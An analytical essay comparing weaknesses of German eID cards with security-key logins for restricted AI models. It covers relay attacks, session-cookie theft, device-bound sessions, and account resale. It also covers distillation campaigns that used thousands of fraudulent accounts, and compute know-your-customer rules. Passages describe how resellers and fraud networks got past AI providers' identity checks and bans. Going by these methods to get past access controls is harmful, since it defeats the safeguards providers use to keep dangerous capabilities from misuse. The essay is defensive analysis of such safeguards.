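Suppose a security researcher has passed OpenAI's identity check, carries her own security key and does not intend to share her account. An outsider wants to use her account because the models refuse fewer of her requests than of a stranger's. The German card's designers considered a similar threat, but researchers still got around the card by relaying its responses, exploiting weak card readers and replacing software on the host.

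In its analysis of threats to security keys, the FIDO Alliance (2022) assumes, among other things, that the user's device and the software on it "act as trustworthy agents of the user". It warns that if they don't, "only very limited guarantees can be made". Those attacks on the German card all violated this assumption, because each needed a malicious program on the victim's computer or phone. So which weaknesses carry over depends largely on how much a security key still protects the user when the computer or phone is compromised.

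### Relay attacks carry over in part

The easiest relay attack uses a fake login page and needs no malware. Origin binding stops this attack because, under W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), the web standard for security-key logins, every signature covers the page address reported by the victim's browser.

The German card's answers don't include the website's address. The eID client checks the website instead, and in Morgner and Oepen's relay, that client ran on the attacker's computer.

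Origin binding doesn't help when the attacker controls the victim's browser. In *An Analysis of Attack Vectors Against FIDO2 Authentication*, Berladskyy and Aßmuth (2026) relayed a login, but only after changing which website certificates the victim's browser trusted, which would require malware or physical access. They concluded that passkeys are largely phishing-resistant, and that none of the attacks they reviewed could exploit the standard remotely without first compromising the victim's system.

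The review includes one easy remote attack, which bypasses the standard. The attacker uses a fake page to tell the user that passkey login isn't working and to ask for their password instead. OpenAI's rules for Daybreak members block this attack by disabling password login.

A security key needs a new touch for each login, which makes a relay through malware harder than it was with the German card. An attacker who knew the card's PIN could log in whenever the card lay on a basic reader, without the holder doing anything. With a security key, the attacker has to wait for a touch or trick the user into giving one. The touch matters because people leave keys plugged in, much like a card left on its reader. According to an article published by the FIDO Alliance, Yubico's discounted pair for OpenAI users includes a small key designed to stay in a laptop port.

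Neither origin binding nor the touch measures distance. The signature shows which web address requested it and that someone touched the key, but not whether that person was sitting at the computer that is now logged in. Timing the response wouldn't establish this, because people take a variable number of seconds to touch a key, and in distance bounding an uncertainty of one second corresponds to 150,000 kilometres.

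### The Bluetooth check for phones

People can also log in on a computer with a passkey stored on their phone, and here the standard does include a proximity check. The computer displays a QR code, the user scans it, and the phone signs the challenge. Without the proximity check, an attacker could show the QR code on a fake page and persuade someone in another country to scan it.

The FIDO Alliance's *Proximity Exchange Protocol* (2026), a working draft with no official standing, describes how Bluetooth prevents this. After scanning the code, the phone broadcasts a short encrypted message over Bluetooth. The computer needs the contents of this message to connect to the phone, so a computer out of range can't complete the login. The rest of the exchange can then travel over the internet.

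In *Is the BLE advertisement message really necessary?*, Zhao (2023) asked developers whether the BLE advertisement was worth the trouble. Tim Cappalli, a contributor to the draft, replied that someone can scan a QR code from afar or display it in a remote session. Zhao also asked whether malware on the computer could receive the broadcast too. Cappalli answered that if the browser is compromised, "all bets are off".

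The check is much cruder than distance bounding. It establishes only that a receiver is within radio range of the phone, so an attacker with a Bluetooth radio near the victim can still pass it. Berladskyy and Aßmuth rate this kind of attack as medium difficulty, because the attacker has to be nearby and the victim has to fall for a fake page. The check does stop attackers who have only a website, and such attackers can target far more people.

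The physical key that OpenAI requires does not use this check. Yubico's *CTAP 2.3*, a guide to the protocol between hosts and keys, notes that the phone method does not apply to separate security keys. These keys plug into the host or touch it, so they are close to the victim's computer, as the German card was when Morgner and Oepen relayed it.

### A touch without a display

In 2010, Morgner and Oepen could bypass a card reader's PIN pad because the reader also accepted the PIN from the host. The touch check on a security key does not share this flaw, because software on the host can't press the button and the signature records whether someone touched the key.

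The lack of a display carries over fully. Most security keys have only a light that flashes when they are waiting for a touch. W3C calls the touch a "test of user presence", and its result is yes or no. A key without a display relies on the host to show the user what the request is for, a weakness it shares with BSI's standard reader.

Windows shows the name of the service in its own prompt, which is useful on an uninfected computer, but malware can disguise that prompt. In a user study reported in *Breaching Security Keys without Root* (Mahdad, Jubur and Saxena, 2024), participants approved about 96% of disguised requests to log in to a service other than the one they wanted. So a researcher might touch her key to open her email and let an attacker into her AI account instead.

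Users who think they are logging in may approve a different operation on the security key. *CTRAPS* (2024) describes flaws in the protocol between host and key that allow this, and proposes countermeasures.

A key can also verify its user with a PIN or a fingerprint. The user types the PIN on the host, which encrypts it and sends it to the key. Encryption protects the PIN from someone listening in on the connection, but not from a program that records typing, and BSI's basic reader has the same weakness. A fingerprint key does the whole check internally, so there is no PIN on the host to steal. The same is true of a standard reader if the holder has to enter the PIN on its pad.

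The difference matters less against a remote attacker than it did with the card, because even with a stolen PIN, someone still has to touch the key. It matters more if someone can take the key. A colleague who has seen the PIN could use the key while its owner is at lunch, but would have trouble if it required a fingerprint. Fingerprint sensors don't work well for everyone, so requiring them would exclude some people.

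A fingerprint check doesn't show users what they are approving. For that, they need what the FIDO Alliance calls transaction confirmation, in which a secure display shows the name of the service and the details of the transaction before the user agrees. BSI's comfort reader had such a display, but on security keys it is optional. A phone's screen is a weaker substitute because malware on the phone may be able to change what it shows.

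### The session after the login

After OpenAI verifies the security key's signature, it usually gives the browser a session cookie, a small file that the browser sends with every later request. Anyone who presents the cookie counts as logged in, without using the key. For an attacker with malware on the computer, copying the cookie is much easier than defeating the key.

In *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials*, Google engineers Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026) describe how criminals steal cookies at scale. Malware copies existing cookies from the browser or waits for the user to log in to more accounts, then sends the cookies to a server the criminals control. The criminals often bundle and sell the access. The engineers say software alone cannot reliably prevent this theft on any operating system, because advanced malware can read the files and memory where browsers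 keep their cookies.

The weakness in the host's software therefore carries over fully to security keys. The sPACE attack on the German card required the victim to type the PIN into a fake app, but an attacker can gain access to an AI account even when the victim logs in on the genuine website with a genuine key. The FIDO Alliance considers preventing malicious software outside the scope of its standards, much as BSI left the cardholder responsible for securing the phone.

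OpenAI's *Managing active sessions in ChatGPT* explains that a session can belong to a browser or to an OpenAI app such as Codex, the company's coding tool. Developers' own programs use API keys, which are a separate target, and OpenAI advises users who suspect a theft to delete their keys.

The security key makes recovery easier. Malware that used it did not obtain the private key, so removing the malware may restore the user's full control of the security key. But this does not end a session that the attacker has already copied. OpenAI lets users of Advanced Account Security review their sessions and log out of all of them. The session list is not available for accounts linked to an organisation's single sign-on, so those users have to rely on the organisation.

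### One approval, thousands of requests

Session length matters more for an AI account than for many uses of an eID card. Someone might use an eID card to authorise a single transaction, such as signing up for a phone contract, but touch a security key once and stay logged in to an AI service for, to use an invented figure, eight hours. In this made-up example, a person types 20 requests an hour during that session, while an agent, a program in which the model works through many steps on its own, makes 600.

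| Invented example | eID check | AI login, person | AI login, agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals by the user | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Length of access | One transaction | 8 hours | 8 hours |
| Requests per hour | Does not apply | 20 | 600 |
| Requests that one approval covers | 1 | 160 | 4,800 |
| Requests left for a thief who copies the session after 2 hours | 0 | 120 | 3,600 |

The thief could also run an agent on an account whose owner only types, so the last column is more relevant for both kinds of user.

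A single fraudulent contract could harm the cardholder more than thousands of innocuous questions to a model, so the number of requests does not measure harm. Usage limits would probably also reduce that number. Like AI logins, many eID logins open a session, for example at a pension office. But when the card authorises a single transaction, each further fraud needs another approval, whereas a thief who has copied an AI session doesn't need the key again until the session ends.

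### Shorter sessions

OpenAI shortens sessions for users of Advanced Account Security to limit the harm if someone compromises a device or an active session. In the example, a thief who copies an eight-hour session halfway through gets four hours of access, enough for 2,400 agent requests. With one-hour sessions, the same thief gets half an hour and 300 requests.

This works if the thief copies the cookie once and then loses access to the computer. If the malware stays, it can copy a new cookie after each login. The user then has to touch the key eight times a day instead of once, with little effect on the attacker.

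Shorter sessions don't require the service to collect more data about the user, but they make people use their keys more often. *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model*, an analysis by the market research firm Forrester, points out that hardware keys can be difficult for people with limited dexterity or vision, who would face that difficulty at every extra login. Someone who has left her key at home would also lose access within an hour instead of the next morning.

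### Sessions bound to a device

A service can also make a copied cookie useless on another computer. W3C's draft standard *Device Bound Session Credentials* (2025) describes a way to do this. When the user logs in, the browser creates a new key pair and stores the private key as securely as the computer allows, preferably in a security chip that won't release it. The service issues only short-lived cookies, and to get the next one, the browser has to prove that it has the private key.

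If the cookies lasted ten minutes, for example, a thief with a copy would have time for at most 100 of the agent's requests. The browser renews the cookies in the background, so the user doesn't have to do anything.

Google made the method publicly available in Chrome 146 on Windows and turned it on by default for its business customers in May 2026, according to *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026). Ackerman and colleagues report a "significant reduction in session theft" for protected sessions. That is encouraging, but the size of the reduction matters and they don't give a figure. The report also comes from the company that developed the method.

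W3C acknowledges that malware on the user's own device can still use the session, since it can probably request signatures from the security chip just as the browser does. W3C still considers the method an improvement because the attacker has to work from the victim's computer, where the malware is easier to detect. It also acknowledges that an attacker who already controls the browser when the session begins can tie the session to a different key. The method therefore stops most of the trade in stolen cookies, but it does much less against an attacker willing to maintain access to one valuable researcher's laptop.

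It also has gaps in coverage. Google's *Prevent cookie theft with session binding* explains that organisations can require bound sessions only for web apps on desktop computers, not for mobile apps or APIs. Enforcement begins after a grace period and locks out people on unsupported systems. Report URI, a web security company that uses the method, lists Chrome as the only browser to have shipped it. Users of its service whose computers lack suitable hardware get an ordinary session.

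Device-bound sessions can lose their protection without any visible error. Helme's *Everything I learned shipping Device Bound Session Credentials* describes problems that Report URI found after introducing the method. Some caused random logouts. Two were worse because they silently turned bound sessions back into ordinary ones, so the company would have kept relying on a protection it no longer had.

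Binding a session to a device has little effect on privacy. The browser creates a separate key for each session, so websites can't use the keys to track someone across sites, and the service receives no device identifier. OpenAI does not mention device binding in its description of Advanced Account Security.

### Fresh approval for sensitive requests

A service could ask for another touch of the security key before it carries out a sensitive request. A thief with a copied session could not then complete that request without the key. The German card works this way when each transaction needs its own PIN entry.

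Forrester sees a dilemma in how often to require the key. If every request to the model needs it, developers can't fully automate their work, and services may stop when nobody is there to touch the key. If some requests don't need it, a thief can use a stolen session. Forrester wrongly calls this vulnerability unique to OpenAI's case, since any website that keeps users logged in has it. The dilemma is real, though, and more serious for AI because agents make so many requests.

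Requiring a touch only for sensitive requests would fall between the two extremes. In the invented example, 600 touches an hour would be unworkable, but if one request in a hundred counted as sensitive, the agent's owner would have to approve only six an hour, or 48 in a session. A person could do that during the day, but not overnight, and would probably be paying little attention by the fortieth approval.

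The service also has to decide which requests are sensitive. This is easier for account changes than for questions about computer security. Berladskyy and Aßmuth point out that an attacker who registers their own passkey on a victim's account keeps access even after the victim changes the password. Asking for an existing key before adding another would guard against this with little inconvenience to users, because they rarely add keys. OpenAI already warns users that they may have to complete a secure login before switching off Advanced Account Security.

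Fresh approval doesn't solve the problem that the key has no display. If malware is running on the computer, the user may touch the key for what looks like her own request and approve the attacker's instead. The FIDO Alliance writes that protection against misuse of a logged-in session requires transaction confirmation, which the key must support and the service must use. For the few requests that justify it, a separate device with its own display would be safer than another touch on a key with a flashing light.

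Security keys burden some users more than others. Repeated approval is hardest for people who find the key difficult to handle, and someone who loses it mid-project can't continue. Forrester adds that hardware keys may be unavailable in some countries, so a rule that requires them may exclude people there.

### Checking the device

Session binding doesn't show whether the computer is secure. W3C states that its draft gives no guarantee about which device a session belongs to or what state that device is in. A service could separately ask for evidence of the device's state, such as an attestation that the operating system is up to date and unaltered.

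Such a check would exclude some badly maintained computers, which helps because many thefts rely on ordinary malware. But a computer could pass while running malicious software that doesn't alter the system, and a Trojan could falsify the report, as with attestation for the German eID client. OpenAI's check of the applicant's device at enrolment is weak evidence that the same laptop is secure six months later. No one appears to have published a test of how well repeated checks would protect AI accounts.

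These checks also require more information than a bound session does, including details of the user's system and perhaps the software on it. A researcher working on confidential vulnerabilities may not want to disclose this to the service. People who use unusual operating systems, including many security researchers, are more likely to fail the checks, and a false alarm could lock them out during urgent work.

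### Watching how the account is used

A German identity server handles only the login, whereas an AI provider receives every request to its model and can use those requests to detect misuse. If an account that has spent months reviewing one company's code starts attacking hospital networks, the provider can notice and suspend it.

The provider can also check where requests come from. OpenAI shows users a session's approximate location, device and login time when these are available, and it can break down API usage by key. A thief in another country who uses a copied API key may therefore stand out, even though the request doesn't involve a security key.

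But an AI company often can't tell the thief from the owner by the content of a request. An approved researcher routinely asks about vulnerabilities, so an intruder's similar requests are unlikely to stand out. If malware sends them through the victim's computer, the location and device also match hers. There seem to be no public figures on how often AI companies detect stolen accounts by such means.

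Monitoring doesn't need a special device, so it avoids the accessibility problems of requiring another touch. Its main drawback is the loss of privacy. Forrester suggests software passkeys with "continuous, contextual authentication" as a more convenient alternative to hardware keys, but the provider would have to keep checking signals about users' circumstances or behaviour. It could also mistake a researcher who travels or starts a new project for an intruder.

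Binding sessions to devices and monitoring their use seem the best general defences, because they don't interrupt honest users much. They would stop or expose many thieves who have only a copied cookie. If malware operates from the researcher's own computer, the service has only monitoring to rely on, and it may not be able to tell the malware's behaviour from hers. Requiring approval on a separate device with a trustworthy display would protect better against such malware, but only for the requests that the service selects for approval.

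### The failures side by side

The table covers honest holders only.

| Failure | eID case | AI case | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relay | Malware forwards messages between a service and a card on the victim's reader. The attacker also needs the PIN. | Carries over partly. Origin binding defeats fake login pages, and each login needs a touch. | Malware on the host can still misuse a touch. The signature contains no measure of distance. |
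| Bypassed PIN pad | A reader with a pad also accepts the PIN from the host. | Does not carry over to the touch, which software can't supply. | Users of keys without a fingerprint sensor type the PIN on the host. |
| Missing display | The holder has to trust the computer's screen to show what the card is approving. | Carries over fully. Most keys have only a light. | The user may approve a login or operation that malware has disguised. |
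| Malicious software on the host | A fake app collects the PIN and uses the card for the attacker's login. | Carries over fully. Malware can also copy the session after a genuine login and use it for hours. | Binding the session doesn't stop malware that stays on the device, and enforced binding does not yet cover mobile apps or APIs. |

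## When the verified customer lends or sells access

A freelance security researcher passes an AI company's identity check in her own name, logs in with her own security key, and then lets a stranger use the account for a monthly fee. The company has correctly verified her and her key, but someone else is asking the questions. Nobody has stolen anything, and she has good reason not to tell the company.

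She is a willing holder, someone who passed verification properly and then lets another person use the token or account. This is the largest difference in threat model between eID cards and restricted AI models. The attacks on identity cards had a victim. A cardholder who discovers an unknown bank account in their name will complain, and the bank can investigate. An AI company that wants to keep a capability from certain people can't count on a complaint, because its own customer may be helping them. (Governments have the same problem with the owners of AI chips.)

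People can lend identity cards too, but this is dangerous for the lender because a borrower with the card and PIN could sign contracts in the holder's name. Someone who lends an AI account mostly risks losing the account, while any serious harm falls on strangers.

### Mafia fraud and terrorist fraud

Distance-bounding researchers have long distinguished relays by the holder's role. In mafia fraud, the ordinary relay attack, the holder doesn't know about the relay. In terrorist fraud, the holder helps an accomplice pass the check in the holder's absence but doesn't give away the secret key. The accomplice can't pass again without more help.

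A protocol can resist mafia fraud and still allow terrorist fraud. In the Hancke–Kuhn protocol, for example, a dishonest holder's device could give the two secret lists of bits to an accomplice beside the terminal, who could then answer every round correctly and on time. The lists are useless after that session, and the holder's long-term key stays secret.

Some later protocols make this kind of help more costly by building the second list *b* from the first list *a* and the long-term key *k*:

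b = a ⊕ k, and therefore a ⊕ b = k

The symbol ⊕ compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ. Each list looks random by itself, but anyone who has both can calculate the key. A holder who helps an accomplice even once therefore enables the accomplice to impersonate them indefinitely. This deters a holder who values the key, but not one who is happy to hand over the whole card.

An AI account is easier to share, because the login doesn't measure distance and the holder doesn't have to reveal any secret. She can log in herself and pass the buyer's questions to the model. The hardware even protects her from the buyer, because the private key can't leave the device and she can stop helping as soon as the buyer stops paying.

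### Two phones presented as one person

Users can also collude by combining their credentials. EU law requires every member state to offer a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. The wallet can hold credentials such as a university degree alongside the identity card. In *Fooling Relying Parties of the EUDI Wallet Architecture*, Rufini and Visconti (2026) tested whether two people could pass off their credentials as one person's.

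In one example, Alice has an identity credential but no degree, and Bob has a degree. A service asks for a date of birth from an identity credential and a graduation date from a degree credential. Each phone signs the service's challenge for its own credential, using a key that never leaves the phone. A program that Alice and Bob control returns both answers together, and the service accepts the two genuine signatures as coming from a single graduate.

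The attack worked against the European Commission's unmodified reference software. With two Samsung phones, the attack took a median of 147 milliseconds over a cable and 182 over Wi-Fi. An honest presentation of one credential took 139 milliseconds on one of those phones, so a time limit couldn't separate colluders from honest users. Rufini and Visconti used sample credentials on their own machines and did not test any live service.

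The weakness comes from a privacy protection. Each credential is tied to a key in the phone's secure hardware. If all of Alice's credentials shared one key, websites could compare records and track her across sites. The wallet's designers therefore require a fresh key for each credential, and they recommend issuing credentials in batches of single-use copies, each with its own key. This makes her presentations unlinkable, which means websites can't tell that they come from the same person. But websites also can't distinguish two of Alice's credentials from one of hers and one of Bob's.

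Rufini and Visconti's countermeasure, CRESTA, checks the relationship earlier, when the wallet obtains its credentials. The phone's secure hardware can certify that it generated a particular set of keys. The wallet provider verifies this, and an issuer then signs a statement that the keys come from one device. The issuer sees only the public keys, not the name or degree. Later, the user shows the website this statement and reveals only the keys for the credentials the website requested. Alice and Bob can't obtain a statement that covers both their keys, because no single device generated them.

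A separate statement for every possible combination would be impractical, because someone with ten credentials could combine two or more of them in 2¹⁰ − 10 − 1 = 1,013 ways. CRESTA needs only one statement for each set of single-use copies, since the user can hide the keys that a website doesn't need.

The website has to verify one more signature, which took about 0.42 milliseconds in the test, and the presentation grows by about 1.3 kilobytes. The added time and data seem too small to be an obstacle, but the test used emulated secure hardware. The design relies on a function that many Android phones have, and iPhones would need a different mechanism.

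CRESTA certifies that the keys share a device. Rufini and Visconti infer that the credentials also share an owner from the EU framework's assumption that each device belongs to one person. If Alice had both credentials and lent Bob her unlocked phone, CRESTA's statement would still be true, because the keys would come from one device. It would also be true if she kept the phone and answered the request for him. An AI company that asked for proof of citizenship and of a professional qualification could use CRESTA to stop two people from combining their credentials, but not to stop a qualified citizen from selling the resulting account.

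### Resold access to AI models

Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. The developers' aim was distillation, or training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, a developer can choose the questions to improve particular skills in the weaker model.

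Anthropic reports that developers get this access from commercial resellers. One reseller's network managed more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and new accounts replaced those that Anthropic banned.

A larger case followed. Anthropic accused Alibaba in a letter of using almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to the Reuters report *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026). That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer could exceed in a morning.

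Anthropic supplied the counts and made the accusations. The company supports export controls on AI chips, and its February post argues that distillation strengthens the case for them, so it has an interest in how people read the figures. It is also in the best position to judge what happened, since it can see the accounts and the requests.

Many buyers of resold access are not AI developers. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the customers include professors, students, programmers and hobbyists, and they may pay 70 to 90 percent less than the official price. *Inside the Black Market for America’s Artificial Intelligence* (Dagher, Xiao and Feldman, 2026) describes a Beijing office building where about six tenants sell access to American models, and reports that such sellers advertise openly. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray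 Market* puts the building's total at roughly 30 tenants.

Criminals also buy access from resellers. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of a marked rise since September in cyberattacks assisted by AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The warning gives no figure for how many attacks used resold access. Attackers can also use open models, so closing down the resellers would probably not stop most of them, though it might leave them with weaker models.

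Two studies measured what buyers of indirect access get. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 unofficial services whose addresses appeared in the code for 187 academic papers. Individuals who did not clearly disclose their identities ran 15 of them. The researchers tested 24 model offerings from three of the services, and 11 failed a check of whether the model was the one advertised. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official service and about 37% through the unofficial ones.

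In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, through 20 third-party services. Answers differed from the official model's at seven of the ten services that charged less than the official price, and at two of the ten that charged the same or more. This gap could be due to chance, and the researchers did not choose the services at random. A service whose answers differed may also have changed the instructions or settings rather than the model. The study did not examine how the services obtained their access, so it doesn't show that any of them broke the rules.

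These results make the resale market hard to measure from its advertisements. Someone who pays for Claude may get a cheaper model, in which case no restricted capability has leaked. Some sellers deliver nothing, and *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of cybercrime forums, notes an increase in scams that pretend to resell access to Claude. The 187 papers show that using an unofficial service has become ordinary enough for researchers to leave its address in their published code.

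### False identities, stolen accounts and willing holders

Anthropic calls the accounts in both cases fraudulent, but has not published how many used false names, how many were taken from real customers and how many belonged to people who had agreed to help. A security key affects each kind of account differently.

| Case | Who passed the identity check | Effect of requiring a security key | Who might report it |
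|---|---|---|---|
| False identity | An impostor | Almost none. The key protects the impostor's account like any other. | The person whose name or document the impostor used, if they find out |
| Stolen account | The real customer | Large. The thief needs the key or a copied session. | The customer |
| Willing holder | The real customer, or someone paid to apply | Small. The holder can't simply pass on a password, but can lend the key or forward requests. | Probably nobody involved |

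A better identity check mainly helps against false identities. *Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news article, cites figures from the verification company Persona, which in the first half of 2026 analysed more than 27 million selfies that it had rejected as fraudulent at companies in various industries. A customer who willingly lends or sells access doesn't need to fake a selfie, because their own face, document and name all match.

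Tom's Hardware, citing research by an author named Qian, reports that resellers have recruited people in lower-income countries to pass Anthropic's identity checks in person. Antipov describes a viral post on the Chinese social network RedNote whose author boasted of travelling to rural Sumatra to offer villagers cash to do the same. A Hong Kong news outlet then found accounts in Indonesians' names advertised for 350 to 2,400 yuan (roughly $50 to $350). Nobody has independently confirmed that the deals in the viral post took place. The advertisements show that sellers claim to have such accounts, but not that the accounts work or how many there are.

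Villagers in that position would be willing only in a limited sense, because they might understand that someone was paying for their face and document but not what the buyer would do with an account in their name. Investigators could trace any misuse to the villagers but not to the buyer. Treating every willing holder as a conspirator would be unfair to them, and punishing them would barely affect the reseller.

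### How well the replies work

The usual argument for know-your-customer rules is that people behave better when a company knows who they are. For a holder deciding whether to sell access, a simple version is that deterrence works if

p × L > g

Here p is the chance that the company catches the holder, L is what the holder would then lose, and g is the payment. Suppose approved access brings a researcher $20,000 of work a year. Even a 5% chance of losing it costs her $1,000 on average, so she should refuse $300. Someone who receives $50 for an account they never wanted has almost nothing to lose, so even raising p to 100% would not deter them.

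Traceable identity therefore deters a small group of approved professionals better than it deters users of a product that anyone can sign up for. It also works only if the company can connect the harm to the account. If a buyer uses the model's answer in an attack several months later, the victim may have no way of knowing which model the buyer used, let alone whose account.

Identity checks also make revocation more effective, because the company can refuse a banned reseller who tries to open another account. The reseller then has to find someone new to pass the check. But at the lowest price Antipov reports, 24,000 accounts would cost 8.4 million yuan, or about $1.2 million. Buying so many would probably drive up the price, but a large AI developer could afford even several times that sum. A criminal who needs one account would pay about $50.

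A provider can also revoke the wrong person's access. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reports that Russian passport holders, including a paying subscriber in New Zealand, said they lost their accounts after identity checks. Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality was the reason. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* notes that Anthropic may ban verified users for other reasons, such as repeated policy violations. Outsiders can't tell from the complaints whether these suspensions were mistakes.

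If a usage limit allows each account q requests a day, a reseller with N accounts can sell at most N × q requests a day. When accounts are cheap, the reseller can make up for a lower q by adding accounts, while honest customers are left with the lower limit. Limits work better where the company approves each member individually and N stays small. They are also more useful against distillation, which needs millions of answers, than against someone who wants help with one attack.

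Behavioural monitoring has the best public record, at least against large operations. Anthropic says a single request for data analysis may look harmless, but tens of thousands of variations on it from hundreds of coordinated accounts reveal a pattern. One researcher who occasionally asks a question for a friend would produce no such pattern. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training. It has also tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it says fraudsters exploited most often. The published figures don't show how many campaigns Anthropic missed, or how many exchanges took place before it noticed the ones it caught.

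Liability can apply to people whom the company can't identify by technical means, provided that a court can enforce it against them. OpenAI's contract gives an approved organisation good reason to watch its staff, but liability is a weaker threat to an individual with few assets or a reseller in another country. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in Fortune that current US export controls do not cover unauthorised distillation at scale. Dagher, Xiao and Feldman argue that the US government nonetheless has the tools to pursue the resellers. Both claims could be true, since a government might act against the sale of access even where no export rule forbids training on a model's answers.

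None of these measures would reliably stop a careful holder who helps one trusted buyer a few times. For the most dangerous capabilities, then, a company can't rely on customer verification alone. It also has to decide what the model will do for approved users, assuming that some answers will reach people the company would have rejected.

### Detecting sharing without tracking people

To detect a customer who lends or sells access, a company has to notice that one account appears to be used by several people, or that many accounts appear to be used by one organisation. This requires recording what customers do and comparing the records, and unlinkability is meant to prevent that comparison.

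Security keys involve the same trade-off. Their attestation normally identifies the model, not the individual device, so that websites can't use it to track the owner. This also means a company can't use it to tell whether two accounts share a key. W3C's standard allows more identifying attestation for organisations that manage their employees' keys, where the employer has a clearer reason to know which device is whose.

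The German identity card gives each service a different pseudonym for the holder. An AI company could use these pseudonyms to limit each card to one account, or to keep out a holder it had banned, without learning the holder's name. A holder could get around the one-account limit by getting a new card, and the company could not tell from the pseudonym whether a holder had lent their only account to someone else. Nobody appears to have used these pseudonyms to control access to AI.

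Companies could detect more by pooling what they know. Anthropic already shares technical indicators of distillation with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. A shared list of banned people would go further, since a holder banned by one company could no longer sell access to another's models. But such a list would contain real names or equivalent identifiers, and one company's mistake could lock someone out of every company that uses the list. Anthropic also says it uses verification data only to confirm who its users are, which seems hard to reconcile with a shared list.

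Collecting more identity data can also lead to the fraud it is supposed to prevent. For *Credential Disclosure in (EU) Digital Identity Wallets* (2026), Zingg, Kostiainen and colleagues asked 1,002 people to respond to simulated requests for digital credentials. About 20% disclosed their official ID to news websites. The researchers warn that recipients could use such data to track people or forge documents that deceive older identity checks. If AI companies make it normal to show an ID before asking a question, people may become even less careful about who else receives it.

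CRESTA avoids much of this conflict because a website needs only to confirm that certain keys come from the same device, which an issuer can certify in advance. No comparable fact would show that a researcher has lent her account, because her name, key and qualifications stay the same and only her behaviour might change.

Close monitoring is easier to justify for a small group of customers who have applied for unusual capabilities. The company can tell them beforehand what it will record, and they can decide whether the access is worth it. Monitoring everyone who uses a general-purpose model as closely would expose far more private conversations, and many of the people it identified would only be sharing a subscription with a relative or colleague.

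## Verifying the hardware that supplies computing power

A developer banned by Anthropic can look for resold accounts, but if it can rent enough AI chips, it can also train its own model, and no other company will see what people ask that model. Governments that want to keep advanced AI from certain countries therefore also ask who rents computing power and where the chips are. Customer checks address who is renting, and a signed response from a chip may help establish where it is.

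### Knowing who rents the chips

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require cloud companies to identify anyone who rents enough computing power to train a leading model. Microsoft had already called for something similar, but Egan and Heim worked out how such a scheme might operate. US export controls at the time stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips, but not from renting them over the internet.

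Egan and Heim took the scheme from banking. A cloud company would identify each customer's directors and beneficial owners, the people who control the customer or own at least a quarter of it. It would check these details against government registries and report customers who matched a high-risk profile, for example because the source of their money was unclear. The checks would apply only to customers whose total computing operations reached a threshold, set at first near the amount used to train models such as GPT‑4.

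A cloud company can work out an upper limit from its own bills, without looking at the customer's data:

operations ≤ chip-hours × 3,600 × operations per second per chip

Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips for 30 days, and each can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. The bill shows 7.2 million chip-hours, so the customer performed at most about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations. If the customer divided the work equally among ten front companies, each using a different provider, each provider would see only a tenth of the total. Banks call this structuring. When US banks had to report transactions above $10,000, some customers split theirs into smaller ones. Egan and Heim suggested that cloud companies share information to detect such splitting, but warned that competition law might restrict this.

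The scheme has the same weakness as identity proofing for an AI account, since a genuine company can rent chips for someone else. Checking beneficial owners helps if the records are truthful. Finding out what the customer is doing is harder, because some cloud companies sell "confidential" computing that even they can't inspect. Still, a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time, whereas a government can't recall a chip after export. Egan and Heim therefore preferred monitoring and targeted limits to a complete ban on Chinese customers.

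The United States has made slow progress on customer checks for cloud services. In January 2024 the U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) proposed a rule, under a 2021 executive order, that would require cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. The companies would also have to report transactions with foreigners that could lead to the training of a large model useful for malicious cyber activity (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2024). Unlike Egan and Heim's scheme, the identity check would apply only to foreign customers, regardless of their size.

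That rule is not in force. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists it as proposed. VOVE ID, which sells identity checks and urges companies to prepare early, reported in *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers* that the rule was still not final in May 2026. No final version appears to have been issued since.

Some chip sales now require customer checks. Since 15 January 2026, the US government has considered applications to export certain chips to China case by case, instead of refusing them by default. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) reports that exporters qualify only if they meet strict conditions, including know-your-customer checks and safeguards on remote access.

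### The November 2026 rule

From 2009, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, unrelated to Germany's BSI) held that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in another country that it could not have imported. BIS closed part of this gap on 19 November 2026 with a rule it describes as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026).

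According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its advanced chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The same applies if a company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places.

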